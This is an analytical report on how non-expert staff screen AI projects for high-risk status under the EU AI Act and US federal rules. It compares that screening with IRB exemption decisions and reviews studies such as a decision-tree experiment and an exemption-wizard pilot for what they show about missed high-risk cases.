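# Escalation triggers for high-risk AI uses: how well non-experts screen, and which designs miss fewer cases

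## What are frontline staff asked to spot, and what counts as a missed case?

An escalation trigger is a stated condition that, when met, sends a project to an expert reviewer. Organisations that buy or build AI systems need these triggers because recent rules attach heavy duties to some uses of AI and few or none to the rest, and hardly any organisation has enough lawyers to read every proposal. A frontline screener, an employee without legal training, therefore does the first sorting by answering initial questions about a project. This might be someone in procurement or IT, or the person who wants the tool. Researchers have done little to measure how well such people sort AI projects. They have more closely studied a similar, older practice in the oversight of research on human subjects. US universities and hospitals have for decades sorted studies into those that need a committee's review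 and those that do not.

In an invented but ordinary case, a sales manager at a European company has 900 applications for a dozen jobs and wants to buy software that reads the CVs and ranks the applicants. On the intake form, she describes it as a productivity aid that saves recruiters time. When the form asks whether the system makes decisions about people, she honestly ticks "no", because a recruiter will still choose whom to interview. The form goes to a screener in procurement, who has a few minutes to review what appears to be an office tool that decides nothing.

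If the screener clears the manager's form, the company buys the software without a lawyer hearing about it. If he forwards it, the lawyer will probably start by asking what the software produces. It produces a ranked list of job applicants, which largely settles whether the use is high-risk. The EU classes this use as high-risk, meaning that it carries extra legal duties. The manager could have described the list if the form had asked what the software produces, but it asked her about decisions.

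### Two routes into the EU's high-risk class, and one way out

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, defines high-risk systems in Article 6, and there are two routes in.

Under the product route, Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The system must be a product covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that product must also be required to pass a conformity assessment by an outside body. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical example. A screener in an ordinary office will seldom see such systems, though one at a manufacturer may see them every week.

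The applicant-ranking tool falls under the listed-use route, Article 6(2), which refers to Annex III. That annex lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Its employment entry covers systems intended for recruitment or selection, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, names CV-sorting software as an example.

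Article 6(3) then lets some listed systems out again. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes having no material influence on the outcome of a decision. At least one of four conditions must apply (the examples come from recital 53 of the Act):

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicates among a large number of applications.
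- It improves the result of something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a drafted document.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. An example is software that checks afterwards whether a teacher strayed from their usual grading.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing files or translating documents.

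A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. As in EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their performance at work. Software that ranks applicants by how well they are likely to do the job therefore profiles them.

The manager's tool therefore remains in the high-risk category, for more than one reason. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in its account of the Commission's draft guidelines, notes that a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation cannot count as preparatory. But a layperson would call this tool preparatory, because the software prepares a list and the recruiter decides. A screener who has skimmed the four conditions once may therefore be more willing to clear the tool than one who has never heard of them.

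A recent amendment adds a second trap of this sort. Since July 2026, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control does not qualify as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Although this wording sounds a lot like "productivity aid", the exclusion applies only to the product route and does not exempt a tool that Annex III lists by its purpose.

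The amendment comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which also delayed the duties for listed uses. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered through Annex I. Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one harmonised standard as published and the rest as still in development. A system already on the market before its start date falls under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A screener therefore sometimes needs to know when a tool first went on sale as well as what it does.

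The EU's guidance on which AI systems count as high-risk still appears to be a draft as of early December 2026, so an organisation that writes its escalation triggers now should expect to revise them. The European Commission published the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026, with practical examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. The part on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, consultation was extended to 23 July and the Commission promised a final text by the end of 2026.

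### High-impact AI in US federal agencies

US federal agencies use a different category, high-impact AI. The current definition comes from Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It covers AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to employment or credit, or health and safety. Fifteen kinds of use, including pre-employment screening for federal jobs, are presumed to be high-impact when they serve as such a basis. An official who concludes that one of these uses falls outside the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

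The applicant-ranking tool may well be classified differently here. On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which is responsible for federal hiring policy, told agencies that it reads the definition as excluding AI used in evaluating applicants in most instances, FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reported. OPM reasons that when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, the AI's output is generally no longer a principal basis for the decision, so the use is not high-impact. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* adds that agencies had been overly cautious in applying the standard, meaning that they had raised too many false alarms.

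Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected in the same FedScoop article that a tool which assesses candidates and makes recommendations about them will have a large bearing on who gets the job all the same. His objection seems strongest at the intake stage. Whether an official will really review the software's work independently is a fact about future behaviour, and the screener has only the manager's word for it. (The memorandum that OPM was interpreting also allows a finding of high impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.)

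Regardless of who is right, a screener who escalates the tool is correct at a company in Lyon but, on OPM's reading, may be raising a false alarm at an agency in Washington. Evaluators therefore need to specify which rule determines the correct answer before they score a screener's response.

### Research oversight as a comparison

The Common Rule is the regulation that most US federal departments share for research on human subjects that they conduct or support. It sets three levels of review:

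- **Exempt** research falls into listed low-risk categories, such as many surveys and interviews with adults, or comparisons of normal teaching methods in schools. It escapes ordinary review by an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on human subjects, although some exempt categories still require a limited check, mostly on privacy.
- **Expedited** review is for studies that pose no more than minimal risk and fit a published list. The chair or an experienced member can approve these without a meeting. Minimal risk means, roughly, no more than people meet in daily life or in a routine examination.
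- **Full board** review, at a convened meeting of the committee, takes the rest.

The similarity to AI screening is mostly in the first step. Someone who wants a quick answer describes their own project on a form, and that description has to be checked against a list of legal categories. A researcher who writes that a study is "just a survey" is in much the same position as the sales manager with her productivity aid.

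But the Common Rule and the AI Act have opposite defaults. Under the Common Rule, a human-subjects study goes to review unless it fits an exempt category, whereas under the AI Act, a use is free of the high-risk duties unless it fits a listed category. A screener who finds no match therefore sends the study to review but clears the AI use. The closest parallel to a Common Rule exemption is Article 6(3) of the AI Act, which applies when a system is already on the list and someone is looking for a ground to exempt it. Evidence from research oversight should apply best to that step, and less well to the earlier step of noticing that a tool is on the list.

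The screeners also differ. Researchers have usually had some training in research ethics and may file dozens of protocols over a career, while a sales manager may fill in one AI form and never see another. Who may decide that a study is exempt also varies, and this matters a good deal. The difference in experience would make figures from research overstate how well staff screen AI uses. But some exempt categories are hard to apply, while "does this software rank job applicants?" is fairly easy to answer once somebody asks it, which would have the opposite effect. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

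Finally, a vendor can add a ranking feature to existing office software in an update after the screener has finished the review, whereas researchers running a study have a written protocol and know when they are changing it.

### Counting the errors

A miss, or false negative, is a high-risk use that the screen lets through without expert review. A false alarm, or false positive, is a use that goes to an expert and turns out not to be high-risk. Counting either requires a reference standard, which is the judgement the scorer treats as correct. This is usually an expert's judgement.

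Suppose a company screens 200 projects in a year and 10 of them are truly high-risk. (These numbers are made up, and only the arithmetic matters.)

| | Truly high-risk (10) | Not high-risk (190) |
|---|---|---|
| Screener escalates (16) | 6 correct escalations | 10 false alarms |
| Screener clears (184) | 4 misses | 180 correct clearances |

Sensitivity is the share of truly high-risk uses that the screen escalates, which in the table is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Specificity is the share of the other uses that it lets through, here 180 out of 190, or about 95%. The base rate is the share of all screened uses that are truly high-risk, here 10 out of 200, or 5%.

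Of the 16 files escalated to the lawyer, 10 did not need her review, so the screeners seem overcautious to her. But they also cleared 4 of the 10 projects she most needed to see, and those 4 are among 184 cleared files that nobody has a reason to reopen. Lowering the threshold for escalation would catch some of them but also produce more false alarms.

A listed system that is exempt under Article 6(3) is not high-risk, so sending it to an expert counts as a false alarm in the table. But its provider (the organisation that puts it on the market, or into service under its own name) must first document the assessment that it is not high-risk, and the authorities can ask to see that document. A company that builds its own tools would do well to count these cases separately, since the expert's time on them is still useful.

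Many studies instead report percent agreement, the share of all cases on which the screener and the reference standard give the same answer. In the table, that is 6 plus 180 out of 200, or 93%, even though the screener misses four in ten high-risk uses. A screener who cleared every project without reading it would score 95%, because he would agree with the expert on all 190 harmless projects while missing every high-risk one.

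The reason is visible in the formula:

agreement = (base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × specificity)

At a base rate of 5%, sensitivity has a weight of one twentieth in overall agreement, so missing every high-risk use lowers agreement by only five percentage points. The weights change with the mix of cases, so agreement figures from studies with different mixes are not comparable. If half the projects were high-risk, the first screener's agreement would drop from 93% to 77%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity.

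Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of inter-rater agreement (how far different people classify the same cases alike), partly fixes this by discounting the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. The screener in the table gets an alpha of about 0.43 and the one who clears everything gets roughly 0, so alpha ranks them in the right order. But it doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. If the two sets of answers were swapped, so that the expert flagged 16 projects and the screener 10, with the same 6 in common, there would be 10 misses and 4 false alarms. Sensitivity would fall from 60% to 38%, but alpha would still be 0.43.

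## How accurately do people without legal training classify AI systems?

Only one published experiment appears to have asked people without legal training to classify AI systems under the AI Act and scored their answers. They classified about six in ten of the easy cases correctly, but there were only nine of them. The overall score also doesn't show that the kind of mistake they made changed, and this change matters more for screening than the score does.

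*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 people who work with AI, seven with a legal background and nine without. The nine were six academics and three industry professionals rather than ordinary office staff, and they worked on subjects such as cybersecurity, recommender systems and the ethics of autonomous vehicles. Only one of them already knew the draft Act, compared with all seven of those with a legal background.

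The researchers wrote short descriptions of eight AI systems and asked participants to sort them into the four classes of the draft law (still under negotiation in 2023): unacceptable risk (banned), high risk, limited risk (mostly transparency duties) and minimal risk. Participants first classified four cases using only the relevant articles and annexes. They had received these by email in advance and had time to reread them. They then classified the other four using a decision tree of 20 yes/no questions, with at most 12 to answer for any case. The researchers rotated the cases so that eight people classified each one from the text alone and eight with the tree.

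Four of the cases were "obvious", meaning that the draft Act itself dealt with them:

- a filter for unwanted email (minimal risk)
- a system that converses with people in place of a human (limited risk)
- emotion recognition used on patients (high risk)
- remote biometric identification of political protesters (unacceptable risk)

The other four came from academic papers that describe them as complicated. One was a device that measures a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to push him to drive longer. The researchers scored accuracy only on the obvious cases, where the draft provided a reference standard.

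### One more correct answer in each group

On obvious cases, both non-lawyers and lawyers got one more answer right with the tree than with the legal text alone. The nine non-lawyers went from 11 correct answers out of 18 (61.1%) to 12 (66.7%), and the seven lawyers went from 10 out of 14 (71.4%) to 11 (78.6%).

Both groups improved by one correct answer with the tree. That is 7.1 percentage points for the lawyers (one answer in 14) and 5.6 for the other group (one in 18), so the difference comes entirely from the size of the groups. It doesn't support the article's suggestion that the lawyers gained more because the tree helps them structure what they already know.

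It also isn't clear that the tree produced the extra correct answers. Everyone used it in the second round, after practising on four cases, and Hanif and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the results. With only 18 answers, getting 11 right is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere between about 40% and 80%. The results give only a rough impression that AI professionals with the law in front of them get about a third of easy cases wrong.

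### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Some of those errors would do no harm in a screening process. If a screener calls a high-risk system prohibited, the researchers mark the answer wrong, but the project still goes to a lawyer. It is more useful to count "high" and "unacceptable" answers as decisions to escalate, and answers in the two lower classes as decisions to clear.

*Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework* (Hanif, 2023), a master's thesis on the same experiment, gives enough detail to re-mark the answers this way. It reports answer counts for all 16 people together, and precision and recall separately for lawyers and non-lawyers. (Recall is sensitivity for a single class, and precision is the share of answers naming that class that were correct.) The last two columns below are calculated from those figures and do not appear in the thesis.

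| Answers on the obvious cases | Correct class | Banned or high-risk cases escalated | Lower-risk cases escalated (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lawyers, legal text alone | 11 of 18 | 8 of 8 | 5 of 10 |
| Non-lawyers, decision tree | 12 of 18 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 8 |
| Lawyers, legal text alone | 10 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 6 |
| Lawyers, decision tree | 11 of 14 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 8 |

With only the text, the non-lawyers missed no high-risk cases and wrongly flagged half of the lower-risk ones. With the tree, they raised almost no false alarms but missed three high-risk cases. Their accuracy score barely changed because it counts both kinds of error equally. A company that adopted the tree because of that score would send fewer files to its lawyer, but might not realize that it was missing more high-risk cases.

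Every miss in the table concerns the system that recognises patients' emotions. All four non-lawyers who judged it from the text would have escalated it (three called it high-risk and one prohibited). Of the five non-lawyers who used the tree, three missed it by rating it limited-risk. Among the lawyers, two of the four who used the text missed it, as did one of the three who used the tree.

With only three misses among nine people, all three would fall among the tree's users about one time in eight even if the tree made no difference. The participants' reasoning is better evidence because it shows how the tree led them to the wrong class.

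The tree's first question is "Does it potentially cause significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values?" Anyone who answers "no" skips every question about banned and high-risk uses and gets only the last two, on whether the system interacts with people and whether it produces deepfakes. Four of the eight tree users (the article says nearly half) answered "no" because they reasoned that a system designed to help patients would not significantly breach anyone's rights. They therefore classified the system as limited risk.

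Question 12 of the same tree asks whether the system is used to detect emotion. The case description said that it was, so they would almost certainly have answered correctly, but they never reached the question. According to Hanif, most of the people who chose limited risk recognised afterwards that they hadn't fully considered the harm the system might do.

A mistaken "yes" to the opening question does much less damage than a mistaken "no". One lawyer decided that a spam filter might cause significant harm because it could pose a data protection risk. The lawyer then took a while to work through the rest of the decision tree, but still classified the filter as minimal risk.

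The thesis calls the misclassification of high-risk systems as limited-risk a significant concern. The article's abstract reports the gains in accuracy and speed but does not mention this concern.

### Perceived harm and legal class

Technical staff may be especially likely to answer "no" to a question about significant harm. *ExploreGen* (2024) asked 12 AI developers and 13 compliance experts to rate uses of facial recognition, drawn from a list of 138 that a language model had generated. The developers mostly saw the uses as slightly to moderately risky for society. Yet the language model, working from the text of the AI Act, put 55% of the uses in the high-risk or prohibited classes, and the compliance experts' majority view matched its label for about 94% of them. (The experts had seen the label first, which probably raised that figure.)

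The researchers conclude that developers struggle to identify how risky AI uses are. This goes slightly beyond the data, because nobody asked the developers which legal class a use belonged to. A developer could consider facial recognition border checks only slightly risky and still know that the Act lists them. The ratings do suggest that a developer's sense of harm is a poor guide to the legal class, so a form with questions about harm will probably miss listed uses that the person completing it finds unremarkable.

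### Agreement on the hard cases

For the four non-obvious cases, Hanif and colleagues had no reference standard and reported only how far participants agreed, as Krippendorff's alpha:

| Krippendorff's alpha | Obvious, text alone | Obvious, tree | Non-obvious, text alone | Non-obvious, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lawyers | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Lawyers | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
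| Everyone | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Krippendorff's rule of thumb is that an alpha below 0.67 doesn't support even tentative conclusions, and every alpha here is well below that. The tree helped non-lawyers agree with one another on the obvious cases, but on the hard ones their alpha fell from 0.16 to −0.03, just below chance. There were too few answers per case for the size of that drop to mean much, though there is a plausible reason for a drop.

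One example was a social robot that records the behaviour of children with autism to assist their treatment. Most participants working from the text called it high-risk. They reasoned that the children's vulnerability ruled out a low rating, and that the robot's purpose of helping them ruled out a ban. The decision tree asked about these considerations separately, and few participants who used it rated the robot high-risk. Participants who thought the robot beneficial answered "no" to the question about harm and ended at limited risk. Those who answered "yes" soon reached a question about exploiting vulnerable groups, and many stopped there, at unacceptable risk.

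This split matters to an organisation that escalates anything high-risk or worse, because people on one side of it would clear the robot without review. Other disagreements would not change what gets escalated. Participants were divided over whether software that assesses the risk of reoffending is high-risk or prohibited, but a lawyer would see it either way. Nearly everyone put automatic transcription in one of the two lower classes and disagreed only about transparency duties. Alpha over four classes therefore understates how consistently people would decide whether to escalate if that were their only task.

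Participants' temperament also affected their classifications. One non-lawyer rated the transcription software an unacceptable risk because he believed that all AI systems pose significant risks to people, and several participants with a background in ethics tended to call everything prohibited. A screener like this would miss very few high-risk uses, but would flag so many others that colleagues would soon stop submitting forms.

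### Speed, and how far the results carry over

The tree's clearest benefit was speed for participants who didn't know the draft Act. Seven of these eight were faster with the tree, and the group's average time per case dropped from about 117 seconds to 75. All eight participants who knew the Act were slower with it. Practice from the first round can't explain this difference by itself, because both groups had it. Part of the time saved may come from the opening question, since answering "no" leaves at most two more questions.

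These participants had an easier task than the screener in procurement in several ways. They could consult the relevant law, and the descriptions they read were written by researchers with no stake in the outcome. The description of the patient system used the words "emotion recognition", whereas the sales manager described her applicant-ranking software on the form as a productivity aid. Half of the obvious cases needed a lawyer, so participants had not become used to clearing one harmless project after another.

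In some ways, the participants had a harder task than a screener does. The descriptions were only about a sentence long, and several participants complained that they had to guess the system's purpose, its output or the data it used. A screener can ask the sales manager for these details, but may not think to.

The draft law had no equivalent of the final law's Article 6(3) exemptions, so the experiment doesn't show how non-lawyers classify a tool that seems "preparatory", as the sales manager's does.

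### Employees classifying their own projects

In a later study, *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025), people closer to the day-to-day work classified real projects under the adopted Act. 78 employees of one company tried a web tool the researchers had built to guide them through the classification. The paper describes the company only as a global business with more than 100,000 staff, but all three researchers work at Siemens.

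The tool first asks whether the Act applies and whether the software counts as AI. Users then tick items on lists of banned practices, EU product laws, Annex III uses and Article 6(3) conditions. A further question covers profiling. Buttons beside the questions open definitions, worked examples, the text of the law and an expert's contact details.

In the first phase, 11 employees each classified one of their own AI projects while sharing their screen with at least two researchers. Most were developers, product owners or project managers, and all rated themselves at least slightly familiar with the Act. Their projects included software that monitors train cameras for brawls, a voltage monitor for local power grids and a chatbot about cybersecurity.

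Several terms gave them trouble:

- **"AI system".** Users often couldn't tell whether their own software met the definition.
- **"Safety component".** The AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation define it differently, so an engineer who knows it from machinery law may apply the wrong meaning without noticing. (The amendment of July 2026 has since changed which AI functions count.)
- **"Direct interaction with natural persons" and "synthetically generated content".** Both affect transparency duties more than high-risk status, so confusion here should cause few misses.

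The question about product law posed a different problem, because employees have to know whether any of 20 EU laws covers the product and whether that law requires an outside body to assess it. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that this is far more than most practitioners can reasonably be expected to know. Simpler wording wouldn't supply that knowledge, but the summaries and examples they recommend might help.

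The researchers also saw people misread questions that looked clear. When reading the list of banned practices, several employees considered how somebody might misuse their system, but the question was about its intended purpose. This error tends to produce false alarms. Employees often struggled to classify a system confidently if it had many functions or was still in development. Some who were unsure of an answer may have just picked one.

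In the second phase, 67 employees used the tool alone after a short tutorial, while it logged which support materials they opened. Afterwards, 21 of them (31%) said they had had difficulty with particular questions, and nine named the question about product law. Employees opened the definitions and examples most, and the links to the legal text were the least useful support. The researchers recommend an official catalogue of classified examples, and the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 now offer something similar.

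Only six of the 67, or about 9%, opened the expert's contact details. Yet in the questionnaire, having an expert available received the highest typical rating of any feature, though opinions were more divided than on the others. Schnitzer and colleagues take this to mean that people value an expert highly when they need one and are otherwise indifferent. That may be right, but at least 15 of the 21 people who reported difficulty with a question finished without opening the contact details. Some of them may have found what they needed in the definitions, and others may have seen little point in bothering an expert over a trial of a new tool.

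The study's researchers did not score anyone's answers against a reference standard. They say they saw misreadings lead to wrong classifications, but not how many, and they base their view that definitions and examples improve accuracy on what people opened and what they said about it. Self-reported difficulty is a weak substitute for scoring because an engineer who applies the wrong meaning of "safety component" has no difficulty to report. The 46 employees who reported none may therefore include people who got the answer wrong. Ten of the 11 observed employees replied to follow-up statements, and only half of those who gave an opinion felt confident using the tool on their own.

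### What nobody has measured

Tests of how well people classify AI systems are much scarcer than tools to help them do it. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) lists at least ten public tools, including branching questionnaires, fixed questionnaires and chat assistants, from companies, non-profit organisations and a public authority. *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024) had nine crowdworkers sort AI uses by the Act's risk levels, but all nine worked in legal roles, and even they agreed fully on only 48% of the uses.

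As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested how accurately public servants, procurement staff or clinicians classify AI systems, although many of them will have to do so.

Nobody has measured the sensitivity of ordinary frontline staff on a realistic mix of projects. Such a study would need working screeners to read forms written by colleagues who want quick approval, with most of the projects harmless, and an expert to classify the projects the screeners cleared. The closest evidence comes from nine AI professionals without legal training, who applied a draft of the law to one system for reading patients' emotions. Six of the nine would have sent it to a lawyer.

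## How accurate are researchers who decide for themselves that a study is exempt?

Non-expert screening has been tested on a much larger scale in research oversight than in AI. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers at ten US universities put 542 studies through an exemption wizard, an online form that uses a researcher's answers to decide whether a study is exempt. The universities' IRBs judged the same studies independently. The wizard reached a decision on about half of them, and 81% of those decisions matched the IRB's. The Association for Psychological Science's summary of the trial, *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*, suggests that agreement might have been as high as 94%. But that figure leaves out the researchers' own misunderstandings, which an organisation that relies on untrained screeners most needs to know about.

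The trial grew out of a long dispute over self-determination, in which the person running a project decides that it needs no review.

### Who should decide?

The Common Rule doesn't specify who at a university may declare a study exempt. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of the US Department of Health and Human Services that oversees human-subjects research, recommends that investigators not make the decision alone. In its FAQ, the department mainly cites the investigator's conflict of interest, but also mentions investigators' lack of detailed knowledge of the regulations.

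A conflict of interest should mostly produce misses (studies that needed review but went ahead without it), because "exempt" is the quickest answer to get. The University of Michigan's IRB for health and behavioural sciences estimates that an exempt determination takes less than a week, expedited review two to four weeks, and full board review four to eight weeks. Ignorance of the rules can lead researchers to seek too little review or too much. In *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs* (Young, 2019), an IRB supervisor at a Philadelphia children's hospital says that IRBs receive some studies for expedited review that could have been exempt. Self-interest probably doesn't explain those errors, since the researchers had asked for more scrutiny than the law required.

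OHRP's advice is also less strict than its main recommendation suggests. The office accepts that a university might write a checklist of easy yes-or-no questions for certain exempt categories and let the investigator start work as soon as the completed checklist is on file. The university could also use a web form. HHS says the key issue is whether such a procedure leads to correct determinations, so OHRP treats the matter as at least partly a question of fact.

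Critics of over-review think that institutional review boards (IRBs) spend too much effort on low-risk research. Richard Shweder and Richard Nisbett argued in *Long Sought Research Deregulation Is Upon Us. Don’t Squander the Moment* (2017) that universities had done far too much to protect people from the "nonexistent risks of being asked questions", and had damaged young scholars' careers by doing so. Zachary Schrag, a historian of research regulation, said in IRB Advisor's *The Big Chill* that researchers should determine for themselves whether their projects are exempt, as he says they did in the 1980s. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) has called it deeply troublesome that research needs IRB approval whether or not it poses a serious risk. But it also opposed exempting all social science, partly because some of that research could arguably cause serious psychological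 harm.

Most of this is an argument about the harm a missed review does, with little about how often researchers miss one. If the worst result is that somebody answers a dull questionnaire, it hardly matters whether 5% or 30% of such studies go unreviewed. That seems right for many surveys but wrong for one that records people's names next to their answers about drug use, and whoever sorts the studies has to be able to tell the two kinds apart. The argument is also weaker for high-risk AI uses, which lawmakers listed because they expected mistakes there to do harm.

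### The federal tool that never arrived

In September 2015, the departments and agencies that share the Common Rule proposed using software to handle exemptions. They had some sympathy with the critics, and complained in the proposal that cumbersome and outdated standards distract institutions and IRBs from real risks (posted by the University of Washington, 2015).

*Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (Federal Register, 2017) describes the earlier plan for one or more federal agencies to build a decision tool. An investigator would answer questions about a study, and if the answers were accurate, the tool would determine whether the study was exempt. Each university could choose whether to use the tool and who could use it, and could rely on the result as a "safe harbor". At a university that didn't use the tool, someone who knew the exempt categories would have to decide.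 The agencies expected that investigators would generally not decide for their own studies without the tool, because of the conflict of interest. According to *Unpacking the NPRM*, by PRIM&R, a professional association for research ethics, the tool's possible results were exempt, not exempt, or in need of further review by an experienced reviewer.

About 280 public comments addressed this proposal, splitting roughly in half. Many supporters added conditions, and a large majority of commenters said they couldn't respond properly without seeing the tool, which did not yet exist. Some wanted institutions and investigators to pilot and validate it first.

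Other objections would have applied to a finished tool as well:

- Some commenters considered it a conflict of interest for investigators to generate exemptions for their own work.
- Some thought the proposed categories so nuanced that even experienced IRB staff might struggle with them, so an investigator would need a lot of guidance to enter accurate information.
- Some worried that investigators would enter misleading answers to get the result they wanted. Others replied that investigators can already do this in an ordinary application, and that a good tool could check some of the inputs.
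- One large academic organisation feared losing the conversations in which IRB officers help confused investigators work out where a project fits.
- One large research university saw no need for a tool, since a properly designed office should process exempt studies in very little time anyway.

The final rule, published in January 2017, left out the tool and the accompanying requirement to document exemption decisions. The agencies acknowledged that people had found it hard to comment on a tool they couldn't examine. They did not conclude that investigators screen badly, and said they still believed a well-designed and validated tool could work. They promised a separate notice for comment if anyone developed one.

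This left self-determination legal, with no federal tool and no federal duty to record the result. Readers interpreted the rule in opposite ways. Alan Stockdale, an IRB chair quoted in IRB Advisor's *Common Rule Change Took Six Years to Complete*, was glad that the agencies had removed "a terrible idea" and expected it would have caused compliance problems. Shweder and Nisbett took the same rule to mean that administrators could now exempt all low-risk research. *Don't Let Your Misunderstanding of the Rules Hinder Your Research*, an essay on a University of Michigan site, cited OHRP's statement that nobody besides the investigator has to be involved. The permissive view is the better reading of the regulations. But the agencies had no data on how accurate investigators would be, and the first sizeable data set came from a pilot that was then still running.

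### What happened to the 542 studies

The Federal Demonstration Partnership, a cooperative initiative of 10 federal agencies and 154 institutions that receive federal funds, ran the pilot from 2014 to 2017. The pilot's wizard closely followed the decision flowcharts on OHRP's website. The ten universities volunteered to take part. Investigators needed less than 15 minutes on average to answer the questions and receive a decision.

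The wizard gave no automated decision on roughly 30% of the studies because it flagged them as possibly needing more detailed review. Some involved potentially vulnerable people, such as children or prisoners. In others, the researcher might have power over the participants, for example as their instructor or care provider. These flags are the same kind of escalation trigger used for AI projects. They depend on fairly plain facts, such as whether the participants are prisoners, which an investigator can report without knowing any law.

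Another 120 studies showed anomalies suggesting that investigators had trouble with OHRP's definitions of "research" and "human subjects". The remaining 264 completed the process. The Association for Psychological Science gives the totals and percentages, and the other counts below are calculated from them, assuming that no study belongs to two groups.

| What happened | Studies | Share of all 542 |
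|---|---|---|
| Wizard flagged the study for possible human review | about 158 | 29% |
| Answers suggested confusion over definitions | 120 | 22% |
| Wizard decided, and the IRB agreed | about 214 | 39% |
| Wizard decided, and the IRB disagreed | about 50 | 9% |

The 81% therefore describes only the studies that remained after the wizard had set aside those with obvious warning signs and the most confused answers had dropped out. With 264 studies, its margin of sampling error is about five percentage points either way.

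Of the 384 investigators whose studies the wizard had not flagged, 120 (nearly a third) apparently had trouble with "research" and "human subject", the two terms that determine whether the Common Rule applies. Both are harder to apply than they look. The regulations define "research" as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge, and a "human subject" as a living individual about whom the investigator obtains information in certain ways. Someone who interviews ten managers about their firms' accounting software may reasonably wonder whether the information is about the managers. The employees in Schnitzer and colleagues' study had the same kind of difficulty with "AI system" and "safety component".

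Confusion about whether a project is research can do more damage than confusion about a particular exempt category, because an investigator who wrongly concludes that it isn't research has no reason to answer any further questions. Participants in the AI experiment who answered "no" to the opening question about harm were in much the same position. The summary doesn't report how many of the 120 made that mistake, or whether the wizard caught the anomalies as people typed or the project team found them afterwards. In live use, a form has to catch an anomaly to send the study to a person, and may otherwise let the study through.

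### From 81% to 94%

After a case-by-case review, the pilot's organisers explained many of the roughly 50 disagreements in one of two ways. In at least 10, the university applied stricter criteria for review than the federal rules require. In up to 23, the investigator had misunderstood the exempt categories. The estimate of 94% comes from treating all 33 as if the wizard and the IRB had agreed:

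| How the disagreements count | Agreements out of 264 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| As they occurred | 214 | 81% |
| The 10 stricter-criteria cases become agreements | 224 | 85% |
| The 23 misunderstandings become agreements too | 247 | 94% |

There's a decent case for the adjustment in the second row. If a university sends a certain kind of survey to its IRB as a matter of local policy, a form built on the federal flowcharts can't know that, and an investigator who answers every question correctly will still get the "wrong" result. Whether it counts as an error depends on the reference standard, just as the applicant-ranking tool can be high-risk in Lyon and possibly not in Washington. A university that wanted to enforce its own stricter policy would have to keep these cases as misses, or else add a question about the policy to the form. (IRBs also make mistakes of their own, which the pilot's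 scoring could not reveal.)

Adjusting for misunderstandings is useful for judging whether the wizard's branches correctly encode the regulations, because it estimates what the wizard would have decided if the investigators had understood everything. For that purpose, 94% is a reasonable upper estimate, since "up to 23" is a maximum.

But an organisation has to use the answers screeners enter, and those answers determine whether a project goes to an expert. When the sales manager ticks "no" because she thinks her software doesn't make decisions about people, the form may process her answer correctly and still clear a high-risk use. A score that corrected for her misunderstanding would count that as a success. The 2015 proposal had the same gap, because the federal tool would have worked if users entered accurate information, and whether people do so was in dispute.

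The pilot supports a figure of 81% for investigators using the form, or about 85% if federal rules alone are the standard. The figure could be put lower, at 56%, if the 120 confused cases count as screening failures, since investigators using the form reached the IRB's answer in 214 of 384 studies. That is probably too harsh, because a good screen should spot confusion and refer the case to a person, and some of the confused investigators might have reached the right answer anyway. Still, 56% gives a better idea than 94% of how often investigators could get from their own description of a study to the correct result without help.

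### Misses or excess caution?

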